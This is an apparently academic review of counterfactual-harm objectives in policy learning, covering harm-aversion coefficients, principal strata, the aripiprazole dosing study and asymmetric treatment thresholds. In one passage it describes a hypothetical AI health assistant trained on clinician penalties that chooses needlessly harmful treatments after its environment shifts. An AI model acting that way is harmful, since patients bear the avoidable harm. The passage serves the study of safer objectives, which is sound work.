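# Harm-penalized and asymmetric counterfactual utility objectives in policy learning

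## Decisions, potential outcomes and the people a treatment harms

Policy learning uses data on past decisions to find a good rule for future ones. Researchers in statistics, economics and machine learning work on it, and most of their methods look for the rule with the best average result. A smaller group has proposed objectives that count the harm an action causes more heavily than a benefit of the same size. The two main ones are the harm-penalized utility and the asymmetric counterfactual utility. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) introduced the first, and *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) proposed the second. In both, an action harms a person when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A drug can raise the survival rate on a hospital ward and still harm some of its patients. The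 question behind both objectives is whether those patients should get extra weight when the average already looks good.

### From data to a rule

In policy learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each person based on their recorded characteristics. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) gives typical examples: a doctor chooses which patients to refer for a risky operation, a company chooses which customers get an offer, and a city chooses which restaurants to inspect. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) traces the work in econometrics to a 2004 paper by Charles Manski. Biostatisticians study much the same problem under the name "individualized treatment rules".

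Policy learning starts with a table that has one row per person, recording the person's characteristics (written X), the action they received and what happened to them afterwards. It produces the rule with the highest estimated average utility, where utility is a number for how good a result is. In the simplest medical case, utility is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, so average utility is the survival rate.

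The estimation is easiest to follow for a trial that assigned treatment by coin flip. To evaluate a candidate rule such as "treat everyone over 60", the analyst looks at the people who happened to get what the rule would have given them, namely the over-60s who were treated and the younger people who were not. Their results show how the rule would have performed. They make up only about half of each age group, so each of them counts double. The analyst repeats this for every candidate rule and keeps the best. If the odds of treatment were not fifty-fifty, each person counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the action they got. Athey and Wager extend the approach to ordinary records, where the analyst has to estimate those probabilities.

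When nothing restricts the choice of rule, the best rule treats people with given characteristics whenever treatment improves their average outcome, as Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*. If treatment costs something, the improvement has to cover the cost. The decision depends on nothing else about the treatment's effects.

### Two outcomes for every person

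Notation for outcomes that did not happen makes it easier to see what an average can hide. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. Only the outcome for the action taken occurs. The notation assumes that the treatment has a single version and that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.

The average effect, written τ, is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0) among people with the same characteristics. A randomized trial can estimate it directly because the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance. Ordinary records can also be used if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment was unrelated to the potential outcomes and everyone had some chance of either action.

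When the action is yes-or-no and the outcome is good-or-bad, there are only four kinds of people. Statisticians call these groups principal strata, a term from a 2002 paper by Frangakis and Rubin. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, give them plain names for the case of survival:

- always survivors, who live with or without treatment (their share is e11);
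- responders, who live only with treatment (e10);
- the harmed, who live only without it (e01);
- never survivors, who die in either case (e00).

The symbols follow Ben-Michael and colleagues, who list the outcome under treatment first. Koch and Imai list the outcome without treatment first, so the pair (0, 1) refers to people harmed by treatment in Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper but to responders in Koch and Imai's.

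The most important quantity for harm is the harm probability, e01, which is the chance that a person with given characteristics would do badly with treatment and well without it. A policy's harm rate is the sum of e01 over everyone it treats, divided by the size of the whole population, treated and untreated. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the same definition and notes that the harm rate is also called the "fraction of negatively affected".

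The average effect and the strata fit together through a short piece of algebra. The people who survive with treatment are the always survivors plus the responders, e11 + e10. The people who survive without it are the always survivors plus the harmed, e11 + e01. Subtract the second sum from the first and the always survivors drop out:

τ = e10 − e01

So τ is the share helped minus the share harmed. Standard policy learning therefore counts harm and gives it the same weight as benefit. As Ben-Michael and colleagues note, this lets a policy make up for the people it harms with the people it benefits. But the average doesn't show how many people were helped and how many were harmed. A τ of 30% could mean that 30 in every hundred people were helped and nobody was harmed, or that 40 were helped and 10 harmed.

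### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues build their main example on those two possibilities. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

Treatment 1 never kills anyone, so the 50% of patients who would have survived without it still survive. Of the 50% who would have died, it cures six in ten, or 30% of all patients. The other 20% die, as they would have without treatment.

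| Treatment 1 | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives with treatment | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| Dies with treatment | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With Treatment 2, by contrast, the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have survived untreated, so it kills one in five in both groups. The 50% of patients who would have survived without treatment split into 40% who still survive and 10% who die of the drug. The 50% who would have died split into 40% whom the drug saves and 10% who die of the allergy instead of the disease.

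| Treatment 2 | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives with treatment | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Dies with treatment | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In both tables, total survival is 80% with the drug and 50% without, so τ is 30% for both treatments (30 − 0 for treatment 1, 40 − 10 for treatment 2). The two drugs are therefore equally good under an objective that maximizes average survival. A larger trial would not break the tie, because it would only estimate the same 80% more precisely, and no trial shows which stratum a patient belongs to.

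Richens and colleagues think the tie is a mistake. They write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because no patient who takes it would have been better off without it. They cite no survey to support this claim about doctors, but the preference is easy to recognize. In defence of the tie, treatment 2 rescues 40 patients in every hundred from the disease, ten more than treatment 1 does, and this offsets the ten deaths it causes among people who would have lived. A patient who knows nothing about their own allergies or resistance to the disease faces a 20% chance of death with either drug. Anyone who prefers treatment 1 has to hold that the way a death comes about matters as well as the number of deaths.

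The same thing can happen between groups of people who take a single drug. Scauda and colleagues retell a much-debated numerical example by Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. Among the women, the treatment saves 28% and kills none. Among the men, it saves 49% and kills 21% who would have survived without it. Scauda and colleagues take it as uncontroversial that the women should get the treatment. They consider it a very difficult ethical question whether the men should, but they would give the women priority if there were not enough for everyone. Under a rule based on τ alone, there is no reason to put either sex first.

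Koch and Imai trace the problem to the objective's inputs. In the standard framework, the loss from a decision depends only on the action taken and the outcome that followed. The loss is therefore the same whether a patient who dies on treatment 2 would have lived or died without it. A counterfactual objective takes both potential outcomes as inputs, so it can give those two deaths different values.

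Filling in the tables requires knowing what would have happened to the same patient under a different action, which cannot be determined from survival rates alone. A structural causal model provides this information through equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and unrecorded background factors. Richens and colleagues use three independent background factors: 50% of patients are robust against the disease, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Running the equations again with a patient's factors fixed and only the treatment changed gives that patient's outcome under the other treatment. Someone both robust and allergic dies on treatment 2 and lives without it. These patients make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the total, which is the harm probability in the second table. This figure depends on the factors being independent, and would change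 if robust patients were more or less likely than others to be allergic.

### Worse off than what?

The idea of harm used here comes from philosophy, where it is called the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the action not been performed. Adam Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), calls accounts of this type dominant but contested.

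Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, discusses rivals to the counterfactual account, including a temporal account, which compares a person's condition with how they were before, and non-comparative accounts, on which being badly off is itself the harm. There are also causal accounts, on which an action harms someone if it brings about a bad state such as pain or death. The choice of account changes how many harms are counted. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in every hundred, and a causal account would presumably count all 20 deaths as harms. The counterfactual account counts 10, because the disease would have killed the other 10.

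The phrase "had the action not been performed" also does not specify what would have happened instead. Richens and colleagues therefore specify a default action as the baseline for both harm and benefit. The default is often to do nothing or to give standard care. In the tables above, it is no treatment.

A default action also helps with a well-known objection to the counterfactual account, which is that it tends to class failing to benefit someone as a harm. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) illustrates this with Batman, who does not buy Robin golf clubs that would have made him better off. Richens and colleagues answer a version of this case by making the default to give no clubs, since nobody is obliged to give anyone golf clubs. Giving none then does no harm, because the action is compared with itself. If a shop clerk has the clubs and the customer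 has already paid, the default becomes handing them over, and keeping them is a harm.

They apply the same reasoning to medicine. Suppose clinical guidelines call for treatment 1 and a doctor gives the patient nothing. With treatment 1 as the default, doing nothing has a 30% probability of causing harm, which is the share of patients treatment 1 would have saved. A bystander with no duty of care who also gives no treatment harms no one, because the bystander's default is no treatment.

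This is sensible, but the results can depend heavily on the choice of default, which Richens and colleagues leave to the practitioner without offering a general method for making it. In their own example, if treatment 1 is the default, as it might be in a hospital where it is standard care, treatment 2 has a harm probability of 16%, because 20% of patients have the allergy and 80% of those would have survived on treatment 1. Treatment 1 has a harm probability of zero, because no action is harmful compared with itself. If treatment 2 is the default instead, treatment 1 has a harm probability of 16% and treatment 2 has a harm probability of zero. Survival is 80% with either treatment. Since the harm-penalized utility subtracts expected harm multiplied by a harm-aversion coefficient, it would favour whichever drug the hospital already uses.

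## The harm-penalized utility and its harm-aversion coefficient

To subtract harm from utility, Richens and colleagues first have to measure both in the same units.

### Harm and benefit as amounts

Take one patient after the event. The doctor has chosen action a for a patient with characteristics x, and outcome y has followed. The default action, written ā, would have led to some outcome y*, which nobody saw. Richens and colleagues define the harm as the utility the patient lost by comparison, averaged over the values of y* that remain possible given what happened:

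h = average of max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The max sets the harm to zero whenever the patient did at least as well as they would have under the default. The benefit, b, is the same expression with the two utilities swapped.

Half of the patients who die on treatment 2, the drug with the fatal allergy, would have lived untreated. The harm is therefore 0.5 if we know only that a patient took the drug and died. Since 20% of patients who take the drug die, the expected harm before treatment is 20% of 0.5, or 0.1. This equals the harm probability e01, as it always does when utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death. On a finer utility scale the two can differ, because h also measures how much a person loses.

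Theorem 1 in the paper connects these quantities to ordinary expected utility (E stands for an average):

E[b] − E[h] = E[U under a] − E[U under ā]

No patient can both gain and lose overall from the same comparison, so a patient's gain minus their loss is the difference between the two utilities, and averaging over patients proves the theorem. For treatment 2, this gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The theorem extends the earlier identity τ = e10 − e01 to any scale of utility. A causal model can therefore overstate the harm and still match a trial perfectly, as long as it overstates the benefit by the same amount.

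### Counting harm more than once

The harm-penalized utility is

V = U − λh

where λ is the harm-aversion coefficient. Theorem 1 turns its expected value into a weighing of benefit against harm:

E[V] = E[U under ā] + E[b] − (1 + λ)E[h]

In (1 + λ), the 1 is the weight that ordinary utility already gives harm, and λ is the extra weight. If two actions have the same expected V and one causes 0.01 more expected harm, that action must also bring (1 + λ) × 0.01 more expected benefit. Richens and colleagues describe this as the agent trading harm for benefit at a ratio of 1 to (1 + λ). At λ = 0, the agent is indifferent to harm and maximizes expected utility. A negative λ would make it seek harm.

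With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 for every λ because it harms nobody. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ breaks the tie in favor of treatment 1. An untreated patient scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is worse than no treatment only when λ exceeds 3. At λ = 3, harm counts four times as much as benefit, which offsets the four people treatment 2 saves for every one it harms.

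### Alice's investment

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish harm aversion from risk aversion. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market. Her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so it has about a 16% chance of being negative. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever the market returns, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. The default is K = 1, which leaves the investment unchanged.

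| Option | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Scale up 20 times | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 |
| Clever trade | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $51 |

Cancelling has an expected harm of $51, despite looking safe, because Alice would often have earned more than $80. The clever trade harms nobody because it leaves Alice $10 richer whatever the market does.

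An agent that maximizes expected return scales up 20 times. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A variance-averse agent, the usual kind in portfolio theory, maximizes the expected return minus a weight β times the variance. Scaling Alice's investment by a factor K scores 100K − 10,000βK², which is highest at K = 1/(200β), where it equals 1/(4β). This beats the $80 from cancelling as long as β is below 0.003125. The best factor at that threshold is still 1.6, so as β rises the agent switches directly from enlarging the investment to cancelling it. It never picks the clever trade, which scores 78.75 at the threshold, while the other two options score 80.

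Richens and colleagues call this the "assistant paradox". They argue that it arises because a variance penalty treats market swings that Alice would have faced anyway as if the assistant had caused them. That seems right, but whether the variance-averse agent "never" chooses the trade depends on the numbers. If the trade added $12 instead of $10, the agent would choose it for a narrow range of β around 0.0031. The agent also prefers the trade to leaving the investment alone at every value of β, because both have the same variance and the trade pays more.

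The harm-averse agent maximizes expected return minus λ times expected harm. Scaling up does harm on the days when Alice loses money, and on those days each extra unit of scale adds the same loss again. A loss has a probability of about 16% and averages about $53, so each extra unit adds $8.33 of expected harm. It also adds $100 of expected return. The score for scaling up is therefore

100K − 8.33λ(K − 1)

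This is a straight line in K, so the agent has no reason to stop at a moderate factor. Below λ = 12 the line slopes upward and the best factor is the maximum, 20, which scores 2,000 − 158λ. The clever trade scores 110. The two are equal at λ of about 11.9, and above that the agent makes the trade. (Scaling down also does harm, because Alice misses gains. The formula in the paper gives $108.33 per unit, where its appendix prints $59.94. The slip changes none of the choices.)

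The harm-averse agent never lowers Alice's expected return, which is what the example is meant to show. But the example is an odd way to argue for harm aversion. With λ = 11, the agent weighs a dollar of harm twelve times as heavily as a dollar of benefit, yet it still stakes twenty times what Alice chose to stake. She then has a 16% chance of a loss, and the average loss is over $1,000. The objective allows this because utility is measured in dollars, so a $2,000 loss is exactly twenty times as bad as a $100 loss. If Alice dreads ruin, U has to include that, because the harm term doesn't.

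### What the theorems prove

The paper's strongest claim, that no objective of the ordinary kind can reliably avoid harm, relies on a technical definition. An action is "strictly harmful" if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a strictly lower expected harm. For example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximizes it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

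Theorem 2 states that the expected harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful, for any utility function, environment, default action and λ > 0. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because an action with as much utility and less harm than the chosen one would have a higher V, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

Theorem 3 is about agents that maximize the user's expected utility. It requires "outcome dependence" between the default action and one other action, which means that the best outcome under each is better than the worst outcome under the other. Neither action is then better regardless of how things turn out. Under this condition, some change in the outcome probabilities makes expected utility strictly harmful. The proof adjusts the probabilities until the two actions have equal expected utility. A utility maximizer then has no reason to prefer either, even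 though the default causes no harm and the other action causes some.

The proof depends on that tie, because an action that maximizes expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has exactly the same expected utility. If survival on treatment 2 rose from 80% to 80.1%, the treatment would no longer be strictly harmful, although it would still kill about one patient in ten who would have lived untreated. Theorem 3 shows only that a utility maximizer ignores harm when breaking ties, which is a much weaker result than it sounds.

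Theorem 4 covers every factual objective, meaning any score that depends only on the characteristics, the action and the outcome. The theorem requires outcome dependence for the default and two other actions. The two drugs illustrate the argument. In one world, drug A harms nobody and drug B kills some patients who would have lived untreated. In another world, the roles are reversed. Survival is 80% on either drug in both worlds. Because a factual objective depends only on such rates, it ranks the drugs the same way in both worlds, and in one of them it picks the harmful drug or is indifferent. Adding a penalty for deaths on drug B would favor the harmless drug in the first world but the harmful one in the second.

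This limit also applies to learning from human feedback if the feedback is turned into a score of this kind. Richens and colleagues describe an AI health assistant whose reward includes penalties from clinicians for harmful choices. The assistant may look safe in its training environment but choose needlessly harmful treatments after the environment shifts, even if it retrains in the new one.

The theorem needs a restriction that its wording leaves out. Consider an objective that assigns 1 to the default action and 0 to every other action. An agent that maximizes it always takes the default, which causes zero harm by definition, and no alternative can cause less. The objective is factual, yet no shift can make it strictly harmful. The proof only works if the agent chooses among options that exclude the pure default. An objective that never treats anyone is useless in a hospital, so the exception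 doesn't exempt any sensible rival objective from the theorem. But it does show how little the definition of harm requires, since a doctor who never departs from the default satisfies it completely.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about the claim that ordinary algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts. The theorem proves that such a shift exists, but gives no estimate of how likely it is or how much harm would follow. The paper also uses its own measure of harm, which is relative to a default that somebody chose. A person who thinks the two drugs are equally good, because equally many patients survive, has no reason to be troubled by an objective that scores them equally.

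The proof also shows a limitation of the harm-penalized utility. The two worlds produce identical data for every action, so experience with the drugs could never reveal which world the agent is in. The harm-penalized utility gets the right answer in both because the theorem assumes that the agent knows the true causal model. In practice, the agent would act on whatever model it had. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies a harm measure of this kind to an AI system's internal model and proves that the system's observed behaviour bounds the harm its model can assign to a decision. An outsider could therefore learn roughly how much harm the system expects, but not whether that expectation is correct.

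### The aripiprazole dose study

Richens and colleagues try out the objective on a dosing problem. Aripiprazole is an antipsychotic drug, and the data come from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who pooled five randomized trials in schizoaffective patients. The trials measured improvement on a 30-item symptom scale called PANSS. The pooled model has the form

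y = θ1·a + θ2·f(a) + noise

where a is the daily dose and f is a smooth curve. The estimates are 0.937 for θ1 and −1.156 for θ2, so the effect climbs by almost a point per milligram at first and then bends over. The average improvement over placebo is 8.1 points at 10 mg a day. It peaks at 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and slips to 8.8 at 30 mg.

Richens and colleagues set utility equal to symptom improvement, use a zero dose as the default, and compute the expected harm-penalized utility for λ of 0, 10 and 100. The best dose falls from 19.3 mg a day at λ = 0 to 17.3 mg at λ = 100. They justify such a large λ by arguing that medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. They also report that a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%. Under the paper's formula and published parameters, that dose is about 16.3 mg, which is lower than the best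 dose at λ = 100. At 17.3 mg, expected harm falls by about 78% and the treatment effect by less than 1%.

The 90% reduction in expected harm is small in absolute terms. By the same formula, expected harm at the 19.3 mg dose is about 0.005 points, while the drug improves scores by 10.4 points on average. Cutting that harm by 90% therefore reduces it by less than 0.005 points and lowers average improvement by 0.2 points, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 44. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the standard method selects "unnecessarily harmful doses".

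The harm is so small because the paper's appendix assumes that each patient's noise is the same in the real and counterfactual worlds. A patient who scores five points above average on the drug would also have scored five points above average on placebo, apart from the parts of the noise that grow with the dose. Patients' scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to the dose, with standard deviations between 18 and 29 points within the trial groups, but most of this variation cancels when the model subtracts one score from the other.

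If each patient's noise under the drug is instead independent of their noise under placebo, many patients would do worse on the drug than they would have done without it, purely by chance. The expected harm at 19.3 mg is then between 6 and 11 points, more than a thousand times the original figure. If the noise is also equally large at every dose, harm is lowest where the average effect is highest, so the harm-averse dose is the same as the ordinary one. The trials can't settle which assumption is closer to the truth, because each patient was scored at only one assigned dose. The data show how scores vary at each dose, but not how one patient's scores at two doses are related. Fully independent noise is implausible, since a very ill patient will probably do badly with or without the drug. But the main result depends on perfectly shared noise, which is also a strong assumption.

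The size of the remaining dose-dependent noise comes from two variances, 0.03 and 0.10, which Crippa and Orsini report as the uncertainty in their estimates of θ1 and θ2. These variances measure how precisely five trials determine the average curve, but Richens and colleagues use them as if they measured differences between patients. More trials would shrink both variances, and with them the calculated harm, although no patient would respond any differently to the drug. Crippa and Orsini also found that errors in the two estimates tend to offset each other, with a covariance of −0.05. Richens and colleagues leave this covariance out of the harm calculation for simplicity, and including it makes the expected harm practically vanish.

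The study's utility covers only symptoms, so the calculation leaves out side effects, the more familiar reason for a lower dose. Crippa and Orsini estimate that about 10.4 mg a day gives 80% of the maximum effect, and they note that this may matter for avoiding side effects. The study demonstrates that the objective can be computed for a continuous dose, but it is not evidence about how much aripiprazole anyone should take.

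### Who sets the default

All of these figures depend on the default action, which the user of the method has to supply. Richens and colleagues compare it to the baseline in a treatment effect, since a drug can only be called effective relative to some alternative. The default can also be a policy, such as clinical guidelines that vary by patient, and it can involve chance.

Richens and colleagues advise choosing the default to fit the question being asked. Suppose guidelines call for treatment 2, a doctor follows them, and the patient dies of the allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues think the natural question here is what the drug did to the patient, so they choose no treatment as the default and find harm. This approach is reasonable for judging a case afterwards, but it helps less with an algorithm, which needs a default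 before anyone asks about a particular patient.

They also reject the complaint that, under their definition, the default is harmless. In their view, its zero score is trivial and doesn't imply moral approval. This is fair as a point about definitions, but in the objective the default is the only action that can never incur a penalty, whatever it does to people.

Sometimes the user must also choose which causal routes to count. In one of the paper's cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because a torturer is about to kill him slowly. The two cases have the same causal equations, but Richens and colleagues want to say that Alice harmed Bob only in the robbery. To reach that verdict, they ignore her effect on the other thief but include her effect on the torturer. They argue that these are two legitimate questions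 about harm. They may be right, but the formula doesn't determine which question to ask, and here the choice seems to follow from the verdict they wanted.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. This is a benchmark level of well-being between 0 and 1, which someone has to choose. Richens and colleagues object that this approach can find treatment 1 harmful because some patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2. They consider treatment 1 less effective for those patients but not harmful, since it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would.

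Whichever default is chosen, it has to stay fixed while the options are compared. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show why with a hypothetical choice among three ways of handling latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between two thirds and five sixths of patients. The ranking is circular because the baseline changes with each comparison and because the method counts the people harmed regardless of how severe the harm is. The harm-penalized utility avoids this problem if the default is always no treatment, since each option then gets a single score. Koch and Imai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove more generally that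 expected counterfactual utility satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for coherent choice under risk, provided that preferences cover all of a person's potential outcomes and not only the one that occurs.

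## Weighting harm above benefit raises the bar for acting

The harm-penalized utility starts from an ordinary score and subtracts a penalty for harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues start from the four principal strata instead and assign a value to treating a person in each. In the simplest case, both approaches give the same rule. Working from the strata also gives a short formula for how effective a treatment must be before anyone should get it.

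### What it is worth to treat each kind of person

Each entry in their table is the utility of treating a person minus the utility of leaving that person untreated.

| | Would do well untreated | Would do badly untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Does well with treatment | Harmless: −c | Useful: u_g − c |
| Does badly with treatment | Harmful: −u_l − c | Useless: −c |

Here u_g is the gain from saving someone, u_l is the loss from harming someone, and c is the cost of treating someone, whatever the result. The decision maker sets all three in advance. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that u_g and u_l are positive and that c is the same in every stratum, mainly to keep the formulas readable.

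The bottom row gives different values to two deaths that look the same in the medical record.

The paper opens with the trolley problem. A driver whose brakes have failed can stay on course and kill five people, or turn and kill one. If turning is the treatment, its utility is 5u_g − u_l, so a driver whose weight ratio u_l/u_g is above 5 stays on course. The weight ratio is therefore the number of people a costless treatment has to save for each person it harms.

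### The rule for someone who knows the harm probability

Take a group of people with the same recorded characteristics, and suppose that the decision maker knows what share of them belongs to each stratum. The expected gain from treating one of them is

u_g·e10 − u_l·e01 − c

The harmless and useless cases contribute only their cost. A trial can estimate the average effect τ but not e10, so it helps to replace e10 with τ + e01, which follows from τ = e10 − e01:

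u_g·τ − (u_l − u_g)·e01 − c

Treatment is worthwhile when this is at least zero. Dividing by u_g gives the rule:

treat if τ ≥ ((u_l − u_g)/u_g)·e01 + c/u_g

Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the oracle policy because it requires a harm probability that nobody can normally know. The right-hand side is the threshold for the average effect. When u_l equals u_g, the harm term disappears, leaving the ordinary rule that the average effect only has to cover the cost.

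The harm-penalized utility of Richens and colleagues leads to the same place. Let no treatment be the default, and let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death. Expected benefit is then e10 and expected harm is e01, so treating beats not treating when

e10 − (1 + λ)·e01 ≥ 0

At zero cost, dividing Ben-Michael and colleagues' expected gain by u_g gives e10 − (u_l/u_g)·e01. The two expressions match when

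λ = u_l/u_g − 1

A harm-aversion coefficient of 1 is therefore a weight ratio of 2, and a coefficient of 0 is the symmetric case.

The match can fail once treatment has a cost. If the patient bears the cost, it belongs in the patient's utility, and the harm-penalized utility counts it as harm to everyone whose survival the treatment doesn't change. With λ = 1, a cost of 0.05 counts as 0.10 for an always survivor, who would have lived without the drug, while in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table it stays at 0.05. Subtracting the cost separately, outside the patient's utility, restores the match. That makes sense for money the hospital spends, but less sense for pain, which the patient bears.

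Adding a cost c also makes the rule depend on the sizes of the weights, not just their ratio. A ratio of 1.25 could come from u_l = 1.25 and u_g = 1, or from u_l = 1 and u_g = 0.8. If c is 0.04, the cost raises the bar by 4 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second.

### How high the bar goes

At zero cost, the bar is the harm probability multiplied by the weight ratio minus one. In percentage points of average effect, this gives:

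| Weight ratio | Nobody harmed | 5% harmed | 10% harmed | 20% harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 | −10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

No treatment could clear the 80-point bar in the bottom corner. If a treatment harms 20% of people, it can save at most the other 80%, so its average effect is at most 60 points. By the same reasoning, at a weight ratio of 5, a treatment that harms more than one person in six never clears the bar, even if it saves everyone else. At a ratio of 2, the limit is one in three.

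The rule leaves people untreated when their average effect lies between zero and the bar, even though they would do better on average with treatment. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle policy has this inaction bias whenever u_l exceeds u_g. The bias comes from weighting harm above benefit, and a larger trial would not remove it, since the derivation already assumed exact knowledge of every probability.

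Weighting harm more heavily raises the bar only for treatments that harm someone, which is why the "nobody harmed" column is zero in every row. In Mueller and Pearl's example, with the treatment cost set to zero, the drug harms none of the women, so they get it at any ratio of harm weight to benefit weight. It saves 49% of the men and harms 21%, so they get it only up to a ratio of 49/21, or about 2.3. The ethical question of whether to treat the men therefore comes down to this ratio. Someone still has to choose it, and the formula doesn't show whether any particular choice is justified.

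The top row shows the opposite bias. When u_l is below u_g, the bar falls below zero. At a weight ratio of 0.5 and a harm probability of 10%, the rule favours treatment even if it lowers survival by up to 5 points. The harm-penalized utility gives the same result if treatment is the default. Withholding treatment then counts as harming the people whom treatment would have saved. With λ = 1, their losses count double, which is equivalent to a weight ratio of 0.5. "Inaction bias" is therefore a bias towards the default, and it favours inaction only because doing nothing is usually the default.

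Ben-Michael and colleagues illustrate the rule with a hypothetical population whose members differ in one characteristic. They set u_g to 0.8, u_l to 1 and the cost to zero, so the bar is a quarter of the harm probability. Treatment improves the average outcome for everyone except people near zero on that characteristic, so the symmetric rule treats nearly everyone. The asymmetric rule also withholds treatment from people with a positive average effect but a relatively high harm probability.

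This asymmetry is mild, because the two rules disagree only about groups in which treatment saves at least 1 but fewer than 1.25 people for each person it harms. The same illustration includes a rule for a decision maker who doesn't know the harm probability and measures losses against treating nobody. That rule withholds treatment in many cases where the oracle would give it, but the extra caution comes from guarding against the worst case, not from the preference about harm.

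### Refusing a drug that saves lives

With larger weights on harm, the rule can reject a very effective treatment. In a group of 1,000 patients, Treatment 2, the drug with the fatal allergy, saves 400 who would have died and kills 100 who would have lived. It scores lower than no treatment once λ exceeds 3, which is a weight ratio above 4.

At a ratio of 5, the 400 rescues count for 400 and the 100 harms count for 500, so treatment 2 scores −100 compared with doing nothing. The rule therefore leaves all 1,000 patients untreated, and 500 die instead of 200. Treatment 1 has the same survival rate and harms nobody, so at zero cost the rule never rejects it. The 300 extra deaths occur only when treatment 2 is the sole option, because a decision maker who has both drugs picks treatment 1.

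They also depend on what the decision maker can find out about each patient. Suppose a free test could identify the 200 allergic patients. The other 800 would all survive on treatment 2, and none of them would be harmed, so the rule would treat them at any weight ratio. The allergic patients would go untreated and half of them would die, for a total of 100 deaths. The test would save 100 lives for a decision maker who maximizes survival, but 400 for one with a weight ratio of 5, who would otherwise have treated nobody. The second decision maker therefore has a stronger reason to pay for better diagnosis.

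The obvious objection to refusing treatment 2 is that more people die. Gelman and Mikhaeil have criticized counterfactual utilities along these lines, using a game of Russian roulette. In their paper on the axioms, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki answer that a utility function expresses the decision maker's own preference and has to suit the setting. On this view, a doctor with a weight ratio of 5 judges that four rescues do not make up for one killing. That doctor prefers to refuse treatment 2, so a rule that gave it would be a mistake.

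Koch, Imai and Strzalecki add that standard utilities can also favour the option with lower survival. A decision maker who values a life at 1 and sets the cost of treatment above 0.3 would also reject treatment 2 under the standard rule, and nobody takes this as proof that standard utilities are incoherent.

The comparison is fair as far as coherence goes, but a hospital that refuses an expensive drug can spend the savings on other patients, while refusing treatment 2 because of its harm weight frees up no resources. The only effect is that 400 people die of the disease instead of 100 different people dying of the drug.

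It also matters whose preference the rule follows. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave the choice of u_g and u_l to the decision maker, who may be a doctor or a policy maker, but it is the patients whose survival is at stake. A patient who cares only about surviving, and doesn't know whether they are allergic, would take an 80% chance of survival over a 50% chance. The defence shows that the doctor is consistent, but it doesn't give that patient any reason to accept the doctor's ratio.

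### Why observed outcomes are not enough

A simpler approach would ignore the strata and count a death after treatment as worse than a death without it. Hospitals record both, so nobody would have to guess what might have happened otherwise. Ben-Michael and colleagues examine such utilities in an appendix, which cites a 2021 paper by Babii and co-authors for asymmetric utilities based only on observed outcomes.

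With two actions and two outcomes, a utility of this kind consists of four numbers. Write L1 and D1 for the values of living and dying with treatment, and L0 and D0 for the values of living and dying without it. The gain from treating someone is then:

- L1 − D0 if treatment is useful;
- D1 − L0 if it is harmful;
- L1 − L0 if it is harmless;
- D1 − D0 if it is useless.

The useful and harmful entries add up to L1 + D1 − L0 − D0, and so do the harmless and useless entries. The two sums are equal whatever the four numbers are. (The paper's own table prints an extra term in two of the entries, but the constraint is the same either way.)

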